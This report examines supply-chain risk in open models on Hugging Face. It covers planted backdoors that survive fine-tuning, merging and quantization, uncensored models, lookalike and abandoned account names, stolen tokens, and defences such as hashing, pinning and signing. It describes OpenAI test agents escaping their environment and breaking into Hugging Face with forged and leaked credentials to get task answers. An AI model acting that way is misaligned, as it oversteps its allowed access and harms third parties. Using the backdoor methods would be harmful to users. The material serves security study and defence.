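According to the summer report, 85.6% of the models on Hugging Face, about 2.5 million, had ever been downloaded fewer than 200 times. The most downloaded 1.5%, roughly 44,000 repositories, received 99.2% of downloads. An analysis published on Hugging Face found that the 50 most downloaded publishers received 80.22% of all downloads.

Estimates of how many models have at least 200 downloads also conflict. Longpre and colleagues found 851,000 by August 2025, but the summer 2026 report implies only about 426,000. A model's lifetime download total can't fall, and it seems unlikely that people deleted half of the hub's popular models within a year, so the two studies must have counted downloads differently.

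Hugging Face's spring survey also states that the top 200 models account for 49.6% of downloads. This looks like a misreading of Longpre and colleagues, who got the same percentage for 2,875 models. They took the 200 most downloaded models in each of 265 weeks and removed repeats. Downloads are still extremely concentrated, but across about fourteen times as many models as the survey suggests.

A bigger problem is that downloads are a poor guide to which models people talk to. Friedman explains in *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* that Hugging Face counts requests for certain files, including those from automated systems. A server that fetches the same model every night adds a download each time. Longpre and colleagues give the example of vLLM, a program for running models, whose automatic tests keep downloading OPT-125M, an old model that hardly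 anyone uses.

As a result, small and old models dominate the totals. Models with fewer than one billion weights account for 83% of all-time downloads. The AI Wire reports that one small model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months. It converts text into lists of numbers that software can search or compare, and it can't hold a conversation. No model published in 2026 was among the 25 most downloaded, and 13 of the 25 dated from 2022. The 99.2% figure therefore partly measures what automated systems fetch, and downloads of chat models could be either more or less concentrated.

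### The accounts in the middle

To estimate real use more closely, Longpre and colleagues used Hugging Face's internal records and counted at most one download of a model per user per day. For their main rankings, they also counted only downloads made while the model was less than a year old, because automated systems tend to account for more of the downloads as a model ages. They still describe the result as a proxy for use, not a precise measurement.

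Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, the most downloaded publisher was lmstudio-community, an account that converts other people's models into compact formats. It received 16.4% of the downloads, more than the Chinese developers DeepSeek (9.6%) and Alibaba's Qwen (4.6%) combined. Two other accounts that repackage models, comfy and mlx-community, received 5.4% and 2.6%. Comfy's most popular repositories contained parts of image and video generators, so we can infer little about language models from its share.

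These accounts became important because the originals grew. The average downloaded model had 827 million weights in 2023 and 20.8 billion in 2025, although the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million. A small number of very large models pulled up the average, and those are the models people most need compressed. Quantized models rose from 1.1% of downloads in 2023 to 12.2% in 2025, so they are a fairly large share of downloads but a small share of the derivatives in Hugging Face's table. Models made with adapters or similar low-compute methods are more than half of the derivatives in the table but only 8.8% of downloads. The two sources cover different sets of models, so comparisons between them are rough.

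Models uploaded by companies fell from around 70% of downloads before 2022 to 37% in 2025, while those uploaded by individuals with no declared affiliation rose from 17% to 39%. A user who wants to know who such an individual is, or who else can log in to the account, often has only a username. An unaffiliated uploader isn't necessarily anonymous or unreliable, though, and someone whose copies have worked well for years may have earned more trust than a new company.

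A high share for lmstudio-community means that many people trust one account to repackage models honestly and to keep its password safe. Honest repackaging leaves a model's behaviour nearly intact, so a high share doesn't imply that anyone there changed it.

Longpre and colleagues had annotators trace the ancestry of 2,875 popular models and found that only 7% of downloads went to models at least two alterations away from an original. That group would include a quantized copy of someone's fine-tune, but not a quantized copy of Alibaba's own release.

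The 7% could be too high or too low. In the same analysis, further pretraining accounts for 7% of downloads in the second round of alterations, adapters and similar methods for 5%, and fine-tuning for 4%. These add up to 16%, which fits a total of 7% only if one model can count under several methods. The sample also contains only popular models, and derivatives of derivatives are probably more common among the millions of others, as the Granite tree suggests. But those less popular models get so few downloads that including them might not change the percentage much.

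Users are also much less able to check what went into a model. Models whose training data was documented and public made up 79.3% of downloads in 2022, but only 39.8% by 2025. For derivatives, the annotators asked only about the data used for the alteration, so a fine-tuned model could be counted as having documented, public data even if the original company had kept its own data secret.

### Models with their safeguards removed

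Some people alter models in ways that the original companies tried to prevent, and advertise it. Stokel-Walker reported that Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 openly uncensored models in July 2026, about one in every 450 repositories. Their makers either fine-tune a model on examples of it complying with requests it used to refuse, or find a pattern in its internal activity that goes with refusing and edit the weights to suppress that pattern. People who use the editing method often call the result "abliterated".

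The count includes only models labeled as uncensored, so the real number of models with weakened safeguards must be higher. Fine-tuning for a harmless purpose can also make a model refuse less, without its maker intending or noticing it. But if the count covers repositories, it may include several compressed copies of the same uncensored model, in which case there were fewer than 6,500 separate alterations.

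These models are relevant to hidden objectives mainly as a comparison. Removing refusals changes a model's behaviour across a very wide range of prompts, and thousands of repositories offer such models. This is evidence that changing a model's general conduct doesn't require a large company. But refusing less is not a goal, and teaching a model to stop doing something is probably easier than teaching it to secretly pursue someone's interests.

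People who use an uncensored model know about the change and usually chose the model because of it. But they can't tell from the label whether the uploader changed anything else, and criminals have already used such labels to attract victims.

### Which modifiers EU rules reach

A model's licence limits what people may do when they modify it, but many seem to ignore it. Laufer and colleagues found that modified models tend to have more permissive licences than the models they were made from, sometimes contrary to the original's terms. For example, a model whose maker restricted commercial use can be modified and republished under a licence that allows almost anything.

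The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which include most large language models. Providers must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. They must document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it, though the Act exempts many open-source models from this requirement. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks.

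Someone who modifies a model can become a provider too, but European Commission guidelines published in July 2025 set a high threshold. As a rule of thumb, the modification has to use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A modifier who can't find out or estimate that amount uses a fixed threshold instead, which for an ordinary general-purpose model is a third of 10²³ operations. A modifier who becomes a provider has duties only for the modification, so they would have to summarise the data they added but not the data used to train the original model.

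Hardly any uploader on Hugging Face will come close. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token. Lamerton and Roger planted their narrow loyalty in a model with 32 billion weights, using about 60,000 conversations. If these averaged 1,000 tokens each, one pass through the data took

6 × 32 billion × 60 million ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations.

The fixed threshold is nearly 3,000 times higher. Ordinary quantizing, ordinary merging and editing a chat template involve no training, so the people who do these things fall outside the rule however many users they have. If lmstudio-community only converts models, its share of downloads doesn't make it a provider of a modified model.

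A company that builds a derivative into a product, such as a tool for screening job applicants, can have duties under other parts of the AI Act because of what the product does. The person who uploaded the derivative may be a hobbyist in another country who has never heard of the company.

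## Does a planted behaviour survive further fine-tuning, merging and quantization?

People who download an altered model often change it again, which can weaken a planted behaviour, leave it intact or, in some experiments, activate it. Backdoors that weren't designed to survive such changes often disappear after merging or further training. Backdoors that were designed to survive merging and further training have kept success rates above 90%, mostly in small models. Most of these experiments planted a fixed reply, a brand name or a refusal, and none planted an objective.

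### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning adjusts the weights in small steps that make the model better at reproducing the new examples. If none of the examples contains the trigger, the training doesn't directly correct the model's response to it. But the backdoor shares its weights with everything else the model does, so the same steps can damage it by accident.

*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2025) measured this damage in three small models. The models classified texts as positive or negative, but the backdoor made them apologise and refuse to answer if a text ended with the trigger. The researchers then trained each model on clean examples of the same task. The table gives the backdoor's success rate before and after this training for three kinds of trigger: a string of rare tokens, a string found by searching for one that easily produced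 the planted reply, and a trigger made with P-Trojan, the team's own method.

| Model | Rare tokens | Easiest to plant | P-Trojan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% → 70% | 100% → 91% | 100% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46% → 0% | 100% → 4% | 100% → 100% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 87% → 4% | 100% → 77% | 100% → 100% |

The fall from 100% to 4% shows that a backdoor that works every time can still be fragile. The team then trained the models on programming and maths problems, mixed with some data from the original task. After that, the trigger that was easiest to plant worked in 15–29% of cases, and P-Trojan's worked in 99–100%.

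P-Trojan chooses its trigger by comparing gradients. A gradient is the direction in which a model's error rises fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. Let g_c be the gradient of the error on clean examples and g_b the gradient of the backdoor's error. A small training step of size η on clean data changes the backdoor's error by about

−η g_b · g_c = −η ‖g_b‖ ‖g_c‖ cos φ,

where φ is the angle between the two gradients. If they point in similar directions, cos φ is close to 1, and training on clean data strengthens the backdoor too. If they point in opposite directions, it erases the backdoor. P-Trojan searches for trigger tokens that make cos φ large. It reached 0.60, compared with 0.20 for the rare tokens. To keep the search manageable, the team compared gradients at the model's final layer and not across all the weights.

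Since 0.20 is also positive, this approximation predicts that clean training should strengthen the rare-token backdoor as well, but its success rate fell to 70%. The approximation holds only for small steps. Cui and colleagues also derive a limit that takes account of Δ, the distance the weights have moved:

new backdoor error ≤ old backdoor error + (β/2)Δ² − υΔG cos φ,

where β, υ and G are positive constants. The last term favours the backdoor in proportion to Δ, but the term before it grows with Δ². Once Δ exceeds 2υG cos φ / β, the formula no longer guarantees that the backdoor is as strong as before. Enough training might therefore erase even a well-aligned backdoor.

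Whether a backdoor survives also depends on the later training data. When that data left out the original task, P-Trojan's success rate in the 1.5B model fell to 67%, and the model's accuracy on the task fell from 94% to 81%. With the original task mixed in, accuracy was 88% and the backdoor worked every time. People often mix in old examples so that a model keeps its earlier skills, and this can preserve a backdoor too. P-Trojan may also have made the model worse at maths, which a user might well notice. The same 1.5B model solved 41% of the maths problems, compared with 59% for a model that had the same training but no backdoor.

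Some backdoors only partly survive further fine-tuning. The one in *MetaBackdoor* (2026) makes a model reveal its system prompt when the input reaches a certain length. Researchers planted it with programming examples and then trained the model to sort news articles, which lowered the backdoor's success rate to about 40%. The model sorted 91.55% of the articles correctly, almost the same as the 91.68% for a model without the backdoor, so a user who checked only the new skill would have seen nothing wrong.

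Survival also depends on where the behaviour sits in the model. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) compared three backdoored image classifiers that were trained on German traffic signs and then retrained on Belgian ones. The backdoor from poisoned training data faded slowly, the one written into the weights by hand vanished after a single pass through the new data, and the one built into the network's architecture remained. A malicious chat template should also survive retraining, because training doesn't change it, but only if the next uploader copies the file.

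A backdoor written directly into the weights can survive further training. Cui and colleagues also tested BadEdit, a relative of the ROME method behind PoisonGPT. Its success rate was only 49–69% at the start, and it was still 51–55% after all the training.

These results help explain why safety training did not reliably remove the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents*. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes another case where backdoors from poisoned instructions stayed highly active after further training on other datasets. Training on clean data does little to remove a backdoor if none of the examples contain the trigger, and someone who doesn't know the trigger can't easily add examples that do.

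### Behaviours that appear only after fine-tuning

An attacker can also publish a model that behaves well until somebody else trains it. *Watch your steps* (2025) reports such an attack on Phi-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. The attacker adjusts the weights for how the model will behave after a user fine-tunes it, while keeping its current behaviour normal. After ordinary fine-tuning, the models included the word "McDonald" in up to about half of their responses, and the behaviour persisted after 10,000 training steps. Anyone who chatted with such a model would soon notice, but a user who tested only the skill they had just taught it might not.

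One of the four datasets, Alpaca, counteracted the behaviour. Alpaca is a general collection of instructions and answers, so it probably gave the models many examples of ordinary replies with no brand name in them. A planted objective might be similarly vulnerable, since ordinary training data contains honest answers to many of the prompts the objective would affect. A backdoor with a rare trigger is much less exposed to this kind of correction.

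The idea of a dormant backdoor predates these language models. *Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors* (2024) concealed a backdoor mainly by adjusting a network's last layers, so that a user's ordinary fine-tuning undid the concealment and reactivated the backdoor. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) applies a similar approach to models that process images. It also points out that backdoors that merely resist fine-tuning often leave the published model visibly compromised. A dormant backdoor is harder to detect in tests run before fine-tuning.

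### Adapters and merges

Few people have a reason to download a whole model from a stranger when well-known companies offer good ones. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRATK*, argue that people do have a reason to download a stranger's adapter, because adapters are small, easy to try and often add a skill the user wants. An adapter for Llama-2-7B is about 10 MB, while the model itself is 14 GB.

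*LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of this work, tested what happens when a user merges a backdoored adapter with a clean one. The researchers trained one adapter for maths and one for programming, each with a backdoor that made it mention Amazon when a user asked about OpenAI. The maths adapter did this in 92.5% of cases on its own and in 80% when merged with a clean programming adapter. The backdoored programming adapter fell from 85% to 55% when merged with a clean maths adapter. Attaching the adapters to the chat version of Llama 2, which they hadn't been trained for, reduced the rates further, to 60% and 15%.

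The team merged two adapters by adding their tables before multiplying, so the product BA that changes the model's weights became

(B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁.

The backdoored adapter's contribution, B₁A₁, remains in full. The last two terms mix one adapter's tables with the other's, and nobody trained the model to work with them. They probably account for some of the loss, along with interference from the clean adapter.

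In the 2025 experiments, the team trained an adapter that contained only a backdoor and merged it with useful adapters that other people might have made. An attacker could merge the same backdoor into many popular adapters and republish them without training each one. On Llama 3.1 8B, a plain merge left the backdoor working in 55% of cases on average. When the team restricted the backdoor to the feed-forward parts of the model, the average rose to 96%. The score on commonsense questions was then 84.8%, compared with 87.5% for the useful adapters alone. This fits a result from 2024, when deleting the feed-forward part of the maths adapter cut the Amazon rate from 92.5% to 35% without harming its maths. The method did more damage on a Mistral model, where it reduced the score on a programming test from 34% to 20%.

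After a plain merge, a backdoor that always answered with the same insult worked in only 0.6% of cases, while one trained on varied insults worked in 28%. The effects of a planted objective would also vary, so merging might weaken it less than a fixed reply, but this is a guess.

Merging whole models dilutes a backdoor more directly. If three fine-tunes share a base model with weights θ₀, and Δ₁, Δ₂ and Δ₃ are the changes that each made to it, a simple merge has the weights

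θ₀ + α₁Δ₁ + α₂Δ₂ + α₃Δ₃.

With equal shares, each α is one third, so a backdoor in the first model keeps only a third of its original strength in the weights, which can be enough to disable it. In *Merge Hijacking*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) planted an ordinary backdoor in Llama-3-8B that worked every time but stopped working entirely once they merged the model with two clean ones.

Their own attack isolates the change that carries the backdoor and enlarges it before publication to make up for the dilution. It kept a success rate of 100% with the simplest merging method and 92–97% with three others. It still worked every time when they merged as many as six models, and it worked with public fine-tunes as well as their own. Further training of the merged model on 300 clean examples had no effect, though 300 is very few. Enlarging the change to three times its original size, instead of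 two, interfered with the other skills, and accuracy on one task fell from 85% to 70%. The attack failed when the user gave the malicious model a small enough share of the merge.

All of these backdoors were present before the merge. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes them from backdoors that appear only afterwards. An earlier attack of the second type required the attacker to control every model in the merge, which is difficult on a public hub. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) describes models that seem safe separately but lose their safety training when merged, even without a trigger.

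Zhan, Egashira and colleagues (2026) report in *All-in-One* that altering just one of the models in a merge can be enough to make the merged model show a planted behaviour. They merged an altered Llama 3.1 8B with Tulu 3, a public fine-tune that they hadn't touched. Before the merge, 1% of the altered model's answers contained the word "McDonald". Afterwards, 100%, 99% or 46% of the merged model's answers did, depending on the merging method.

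### Quantization

Quantization rounds a model's weights but is designed to preserve its behaviour, so an ordinary backdoor would probably survive it, just as the model's ability to spell and do arithmetic does. More surprisingly, a model can behave well at full precision and badly once it is quantized.

A model can behave well at full precision and badly once quantized because rounding discards information. If the compressed format can store only multiples of 0.1, weights of 0.16 and 0.24 both become 0.2, as does everything between them. Many different full-precision models therefore become the same compressed model, and one of them can behave well even if the compressed model doesn't. A 2024 attack by Egashira and others relied on this. According to Zhan and colleagues, the attack involved calculating in advance the ranges of weights that round to the same values, then keeping the weights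 within those ranges during training.

The GGUF formats that most people use at home are harder to attack this way, because they use a more complex method to choose the scale for each block of weights. But Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) found in *Mind the Gap* that the rounding errors were still large enough for the attack to work. They tested three models and nine kinds of GGUF quantization. Quantization raised the rate of insecure code by 88.7 percentage points, the rate of planted content by 85.0 points and the rate of refusals to harmless requests by 30.1 points.

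An attacker could publish a full-precision fine-tune on a hub that passes its tests but misbehaves once quantized. A volunteer could then create the misbehaving file by quantizing the model in good faith. Users might blame the volunteer, or trust test results from the full-precision model when they are running the quantized one.

An attacker may not know what the next person will do to the model. Zhan and colleagues therefore designed a single attack for quantization, merging and pruning, which removes some of a model's weights. Their training makes the following sum small:

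L_good(θ) + Σ λ_T L_bad(θ + δ_T).

L_good measures how far the published weights θ are from behaving well, and L_bad measures how far the changed weights are from misbehaving as planned. Each δ_T imitates the effect of one operation T, and λ_T sets how much that operation counts. Random noise of the right size imitated quantization well enough. For merging, the researchers shrank the model's difference from its base and added noise to represent the other model.

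The study tested 13 operations on four models with three planted behaviours, for a total of 156 combinations. In 137 of them, the altered model still misbehaved at least 20% of the time after the operation. That threshold is low, and rates for a common four-bit GGUF format ranged from 10% to 95%. The amount of compression also mattered. With GPTQ, another compression method, one model included the planted brand name in 3% of its answers at eight bits and 99% at three bits. The alteration also lowered some models' benchmark scores. Two of the altered Llamas kept only about 91% of their original scores, while the altered Qwen3 models kept at least 94%.

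The researchers hadn't designed the attack for fine-tuning, but fine-tuning could also activate it. An altered Llama stayed almost entirely well behaved after training on programming examples, but training on Wikipedia text activated the hidden behaviour within 100 steps. The model then gave the planted brand name in 71% of answers, and a version with a hidden trigger responded to the trigger 93% of the time. After 1,500 steps the rates were still 46% and 88%. Whether a downloaded model misbehaves can therefore depend on which harmless dataset the user fine-tunes it on.

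### An invented family of 120 models

Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone uploads an altered model, other people make 20 derivatives of it, and each of those has five derivatives of its own. The planted behaviour survives each step with probability 0.5. On average, 20 × 0.5 = 10 of the first-generation derivatives have it. It must survive two steps to reach the second generation, so on average 100 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 25 of those derivatives have it. The expected total is 35 of the 120 derivatives.

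The survival probability is the most important assumption. The table repeats the calculation with 4% and 99%, two of the rates Cui and colleagues measured, the first for an ordinary backdoor and the second for a persistent one.

| Chance of surviving each step | Children | Grandchildren | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 10 | 25 | 35 |
| 99% | 19.8 | 98.0 | 117.8 |

The middle row may describe very few real backdoors. Survival seems to depend largely on how the attacker built the backdoor, and that stays the same for the whole family. If half of all backdoors survived every step and the other half survived none, the average chance of surviving one step would still be 0.5, but the expected number of affected descendants would be 60 instead of 35. In any one family, either all 120 descendants would be affected or none would.

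The shape of the family has less effect on the average. If all 100 grandchildren came from two of the children, much as in the IBM family tree that Laufer and colleagues drew, the original calculation would still give an average of 35. But there would be a one-in-four chance that both of those children had lost the behaviour, and then no grandchild would have it.

The calculation also assumes that if a derived model lacks a behaviour, models made from it will lack it too. Dormant behaviours break this assumption, because a fine-tune might pass every test and still misbehave once compressed.

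## Can a trusted model be replaced before it reaches its user?

A user can ask for a reputable publisher's model and receive one that somebody else prepared. Criminals have done this with lookalike names, and security researchers have done it with account names their owners had given up. Other researchers showed how to take over a service that edits models across Hugging Face, and in July 2026 AI agents from OpenAI broke into the hub. Apart from PoisonGPT, most of the substitutes found so far carried code that attacks the user's computer. But an attacker could also deliver altered weights this way, without having to persuade anyone to try a stranger's fine-tune.

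### Lookalike names

The cheapest method requires only a free account. The attacker registers a name that resembles a trusted one and uploads a model under it, as Huynh and Hardouin did with "EleuterAI" and a criminal did with the fake OpenAI repository. The trick is older than model hubs. According to Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, attackers had already used it on PyPI and npm, two sites that distribute ordinary software.

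*Exploring Typo Squatting Threats in the Hugging Face Ecosystem* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared the names of 1,020,755 models on Hugging Face with those of the 100 most downloaded and counted 1,574 "potentially malicious" lookalikes. Only 10.4% of these had suspicious or harmful characteristics, which is about 164 models, or roughly one in 6,200 of those examined. Many of the others may be innocent, since people often name a derivative after its parent. But the comparison would have missed an impostor of any model outside the top 100.

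Li and colleagues also found 302 lookalikes among 127,011 organisation names, and 4.8% of these showed explicit malicious intent. They reported the suspicious cases to Hugging Face, but the fake OpenAI repository still appeared the following year.

An attacker can also deceive the people who upload models by creating a fake organisation. *Practicalities of Malicious Models* (5stars217, 2024) describes engineers joining an organisation on Hugging Face that they believe belongs to their employer. The attacker can then read and change every model they upload there. 5stars217, a security researcher, called this the most effective way they had found to get malicious models in front of people. It worked because anyone could create an organisation under any unused name.

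Checkmarx describes "model confusion", in which a program looks for a model on the user's own computer, fails to find it and downloads one with the same name from the public hub. An attacker who guesses the name can upload a model under that name in advance, and the attack can work without anyone misreading anything.

### Abandoned account names

A model's address on Hugging Face consists of an account name and a model name, and many programs download whatever they find at that address. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025), security researchers at Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, found that when an organisation deleted its account, anyone could register the name again.

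If an organisation's models are deleted with its account, programs that use them stop working, which alerts their developers. It is more dangerous for the organisation to transfer its models to a new account and then delete the old one. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one, so the programs keep working. But an attacker can register the deleted account's name and upload a model under the old address. The redirect then stops, and the programs start downloading the attacker's model without interruption.

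Saraf and Balassiano tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two services that let companies run models from a catalogue. Both catalogues still listed Hugging Face models whose authors had deleted their accounts. For each service, the researchers registered an abandoned account name and uploaded a model that opened a reverse shell. When they deployed the models, they gained control of the environments that ran them. A customer could have received such a model without visiting Hugging Face. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models at addresses someone else could reuse.

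The only real takeovers Saraf and Balassiano describe are their own, and they removed the malicious code afterwards. They reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and Google now checks daily for models whose authors' accounts have been deleted and blocks those models from being deployed. This protects Vertex AI customers, but not anyone whose own program still uses an abandoned address. Saraf and Balassiano wrote in September 2025 that the risk still existed.

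### Stolen upload credentials

An attacker with the right credential can replace a model under its genuine name. Programs upload to Hugging Face with an access token, a long password that identifies the account. Anyone who obtains a token with write permission can change that account's repositories, and the change looks like the owner's work.

People leak tokens by leaving them in code or data they publish. According to OpenAI, one of its agents found 14 tokens in a public dataset on Hugging Face in July 2026, confirmed that they gave write access and shared them with other agents. In May, other OpenAI agents had found six exposed tokens and used them on the hub to add a file to a repository in a user's account, create a private dataset and set up small web apps that relayed the agents' internet traffic.

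These agents used other people's credentials to upload, but OpenAI reports no case in which they changed someone else's model. The remedy for a leaked token is to cancel it, which Hugging Face advised its users to do as a precaution after the July intrusion. But the owner may not know about the leak until something goes wrong.

### The service that made models safer

To move people from pickle to safetensors, Hugging Face ran a free conversion service. Anyone could enter the name of a public repository, including one they didn't own. The service opened the pickle file, saved the weights in the new format and sent the owner a pull request, a proposed change that the owner can accept or reject. The request came from an official account called SFconvertbot.

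The service therefore ran any code hidden in the pickle files that strangers gave it. In *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* (2024), HiddenLayer submitted a malicious model, ran its own code on the live service and contacted an outside server from it. The service kept the bot's access token in the same environment. An attacker could have copied the token and used it to propose changes in the bot's name to any repository, but HiddenLayer stopped before taking it.

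The researchers also built an imitation of the service and showed that malicious code could stay active after the request that introduced it. On the real service, an attacker might have used this to change each model's weights during conversion while still producing a valid safetensors file.

Owners still had to accept the bot's changes, but they had good reason to trust an official account that offered a security improvement. The bot had made 42,657 contributions, and Google and Microsoft had accepted some of them. Google accepted the bot's new weights file for one popular image model but rejected somebody else's edit to the model's description. HiddenLayer found no sign that anyone had compromised this model, but could not rule out earlier attacks on the service. It warned Hugging Face before publishing, but it is unclear what Hugging Face then changed.

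### OpenAI's agents inside Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The test used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, with some safeguards turned off. The agents escaped from their test environment, guessed that Hugging Face might host the answers to their tasks, and broke into Hugging Face to get them.

The agents entered through Hugging Face's system for processing datasets. OpenAI reports that one agent uploaded a dataset that caused a Hugging Face server to reveal its passwords and other secrets. Agents then used another flaw to run commands on 41 dataset-processing servers. They gained full control of at least one underlying machine and administrator-level access to several groups of servers.

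Some of the access they gained could affect anyone who downloads models. They took a key that Hugging Face used to sign access tokens and forged a token with it, which let them read files in the company's storage system. They also gained write access to its source code. An agent changed one private code repository and started an automatic test that sent a signal over the network, but nobody merged the change into the released software.

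Hugging Face published a timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. The company had recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions from 9 to 13 July. According to daily figures in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, 4,914 of these came on the first two days, before the agents had entered Hugging Face's production systems. Most of the actions failed, according to Fortune (2026), so the total is better evidence of the agents' persistence than of the damage they did.

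### What "no evidence of tampering" means

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reported "no evidence of tampering with public, user-facing models, datasets, or Spaces". The later timeline supported this. According to its summary, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with the tests they were trying to solve.

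Hugging Face gave stronger evidence about its own software than about the models it hosted. It compared its published software packages with their expected hashes, while for the models it reported that it had found no sign of tampering. It hosted almost three million models, so it probably relied on logs and version histories to check them. Those records should have revealed any widespread replacement through normal uploads, so such an attack is very unlikely to have happened during those days.

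A small change would have been harder to notice. If an agent had used one of the 14 leaked tokens to upload new weights, the history would have shown an ordinary update from the account's owner. There is no evidence that this happened. But Hugging Face could not have ruled it out just by looking for uploads from unknown accounts, and it asked users to review their recent activity.

The two companies also describe the source code differently. According to noze's summary, Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised commits (saved changes) or branches, whereas OpenAI reports a modified repository and a branch that was later deleted. Both can be right if Hugging Face meant changes that reached its released software, which is how Dubach describes the finding in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Dubach also warns that the absence of a malicious release does not prove the agents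 lacked write access.

Outsiders have confirmed parts of the story. According to breached.company, accounts from OpenAI, Hugging Face, JFrog, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research agree on the forensic evidence. But METR and Redwood assessed the agents' behavior, so the finding about public models still rests mainly on Hugging Face's review.

The agents also had no reason to replace a public model, because doing so wouldn't have helped them get the test answers they wanted. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune that whenever an agent sent the cloud service a destructive command, the agent used a setting that only simulated the result. An intruder who wanted to replace a model might have used the same access to try, but it isn't clear that they would have succeeded, because the forged storage token OpenAI describes was for reading files.

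Hugging Face fixed the flaws the agents had used to get in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. Users still cannot tell from these measures whether a model had a hidden objective when its publisher uploaded it.

### Checking the file

SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number called a hash. The publisher computes the hash of the original file, and the user does the same for the download. If even one weight differs, the hashes will almost certainly differ. Finding a second file with a chosen hash by trial and error would take about 2²⁵⁶ (roughly 10⁷⁷) attempts.

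The user also has to get the expected hash from a trustworthy source, because an attacker who controls a repository can replace both the model and its published hash. For example, the attacker behind the fake OpenAI page could have published a hash that matched the malware.

### Pinning a version

On Hugging Face, each saved version of a model, called a commit, has an identifier calculated from its contents and history. Programs usually request the latest version, but a developer can "pin" a model by naming a particular commit.

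If someone later uploads a different model with a stolen token, a program pinned to an earlier commit will still request the old model. If someone takes over an abandoned account name, the new repository won't contain the old commit, so the download should fail. Saraf and Balassiano recommend pinning and, for sensitive uses, keeping a checked copy in the organisation's own storage. They found thousands of vulnerable projects, which suggests that many developers do neither.

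OpenAI's agents got a storage system inside the company's network to save their own software package under the name of a trusted one. OpenAI found no evidence that any other program ran it. A program that requested the trusted package by name alone could have received the substitute. Checking for the expected hash would have led the program to reject it.

Pinning preserves whatever was in the chosen version, including anything harmful. Someone who pinned the first version of one of Mir2k's models would have avoided the malicious chat template added later, but that version already had the trojan at the end of the file.

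### Signing a model

A digital signature connects the files to a publisher. It works in four steps:

1. The publisher creates two related keys, keeps the private one secret and distributes the public one.
2. The publisher makes a list, called a manifest, with the hash of every file in the model.
3. The publisher uses the private key to sign the manifest.
4. The user checks the signature with the public key, then computes the hashes of the downloaded files and compares them with the manifest.

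If an attacker changes a file, its hash no longer matches the one in the manifest, and if they update the manifest to match, its signature becomes invalid. The manifest has to cover the settings and chat template as well as the weights, because an attacker could change anything it leaves out without invalidating the signature.

Tools for signing models exist, but adoption seems limited. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released one in April 2025, and Nvidia began signing models in its own catalogue that year. Hugging Face has let uploaders sign their commits but has not required it.

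The table compares what pinning and signing do against each kind of replacement. We assume the user knows which publisher's signature to expect and, except in the first row, pinned a version before the attack.

| How the attacker replaces the model | Pinned version | Publisher's signature |
|---|---|---|
| Lookalike name | No help, because the user pins the impostor's model | Reveals the wrong signer |
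| Abandoned account name | The download fails | Reveals the wrong signer |
| Stolen upload token | The user keeps the old model | Reveals the change unless the thief also has the signing key |
| Compromised conversion service | The user keeps the old model | No help if the owner accepts and signs the altered file |
| Intrusion into the hub | Reveals the change if the user also checks the hashes | Reveals the change unless the intruder has the signing key |

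A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed these exact files, but not that the signer was the key's rightful owner. In July, Hugging Face's storage system accepted the agents' forged token because they had signed it with the company's own key. That key wasn't for signing models, but a stolen model-signing key would cause the same problem.

Signatures also become less useful when people alter a model. Alibaba's signature on Qwen can't cover a volunteer's quantized copy, because the files have different hashes. The volunteer can sign the new files so users can verify who published them, but that signature would still be valid if the volunteer had trained a secret loyalty into the model before quantizing it.

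## Can a planted behaviour be found before a model is used?

A planted behaviour can sometimes be found before a model is used. Researchers can find many simple backdoors without knowing the trigger, especially if they also have the model the suspect one was made from. They do worse when the trigger is a topic or situation instead of a fixed phrase, and they have tested these methods very little on planted objectives. Nobody seems to have run such a test across a public hub, where even a very accurate test would probably flag far more clean models than tampered ones.

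A model with a hidden behaviour in its weights can pass both file scans and signature checks. Researchers therefore compare the model with its base model, try to make it reveal its trigger, or check whether it descends from the parent model its uploader named.

### What the base model adds

Let W_base be a table of weights in the base model and W_new the same table in the derivative. The difference is

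ΔW = W_new − W_base.

ΔW, the difference between a model's weights and the original's, is zero everywhere only for an exact copy. Honest fine-tuning also changes the weights, so a nonzero ΔW doesn't show that a behaviour was planted. For example, training a model to answer legal questions while favouring one law firm changes the weights slightly differently from training it only to answer the questions, but a reviewer sees just the total change and can't tell which part, if any, came from the favouritism.

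Subtracting the base model's weights still helps, because it removes what the two models share. The reviewer then has to explain only what the new training did, not how the model spells or does arithmetic. But if the maker of the base model planted a behaviour, both models have it and the subtraction removes it too. If the uploader named the wrong base model, the reviewer can learn little from ΔW about what the uploader did.

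### Traces of narrow training

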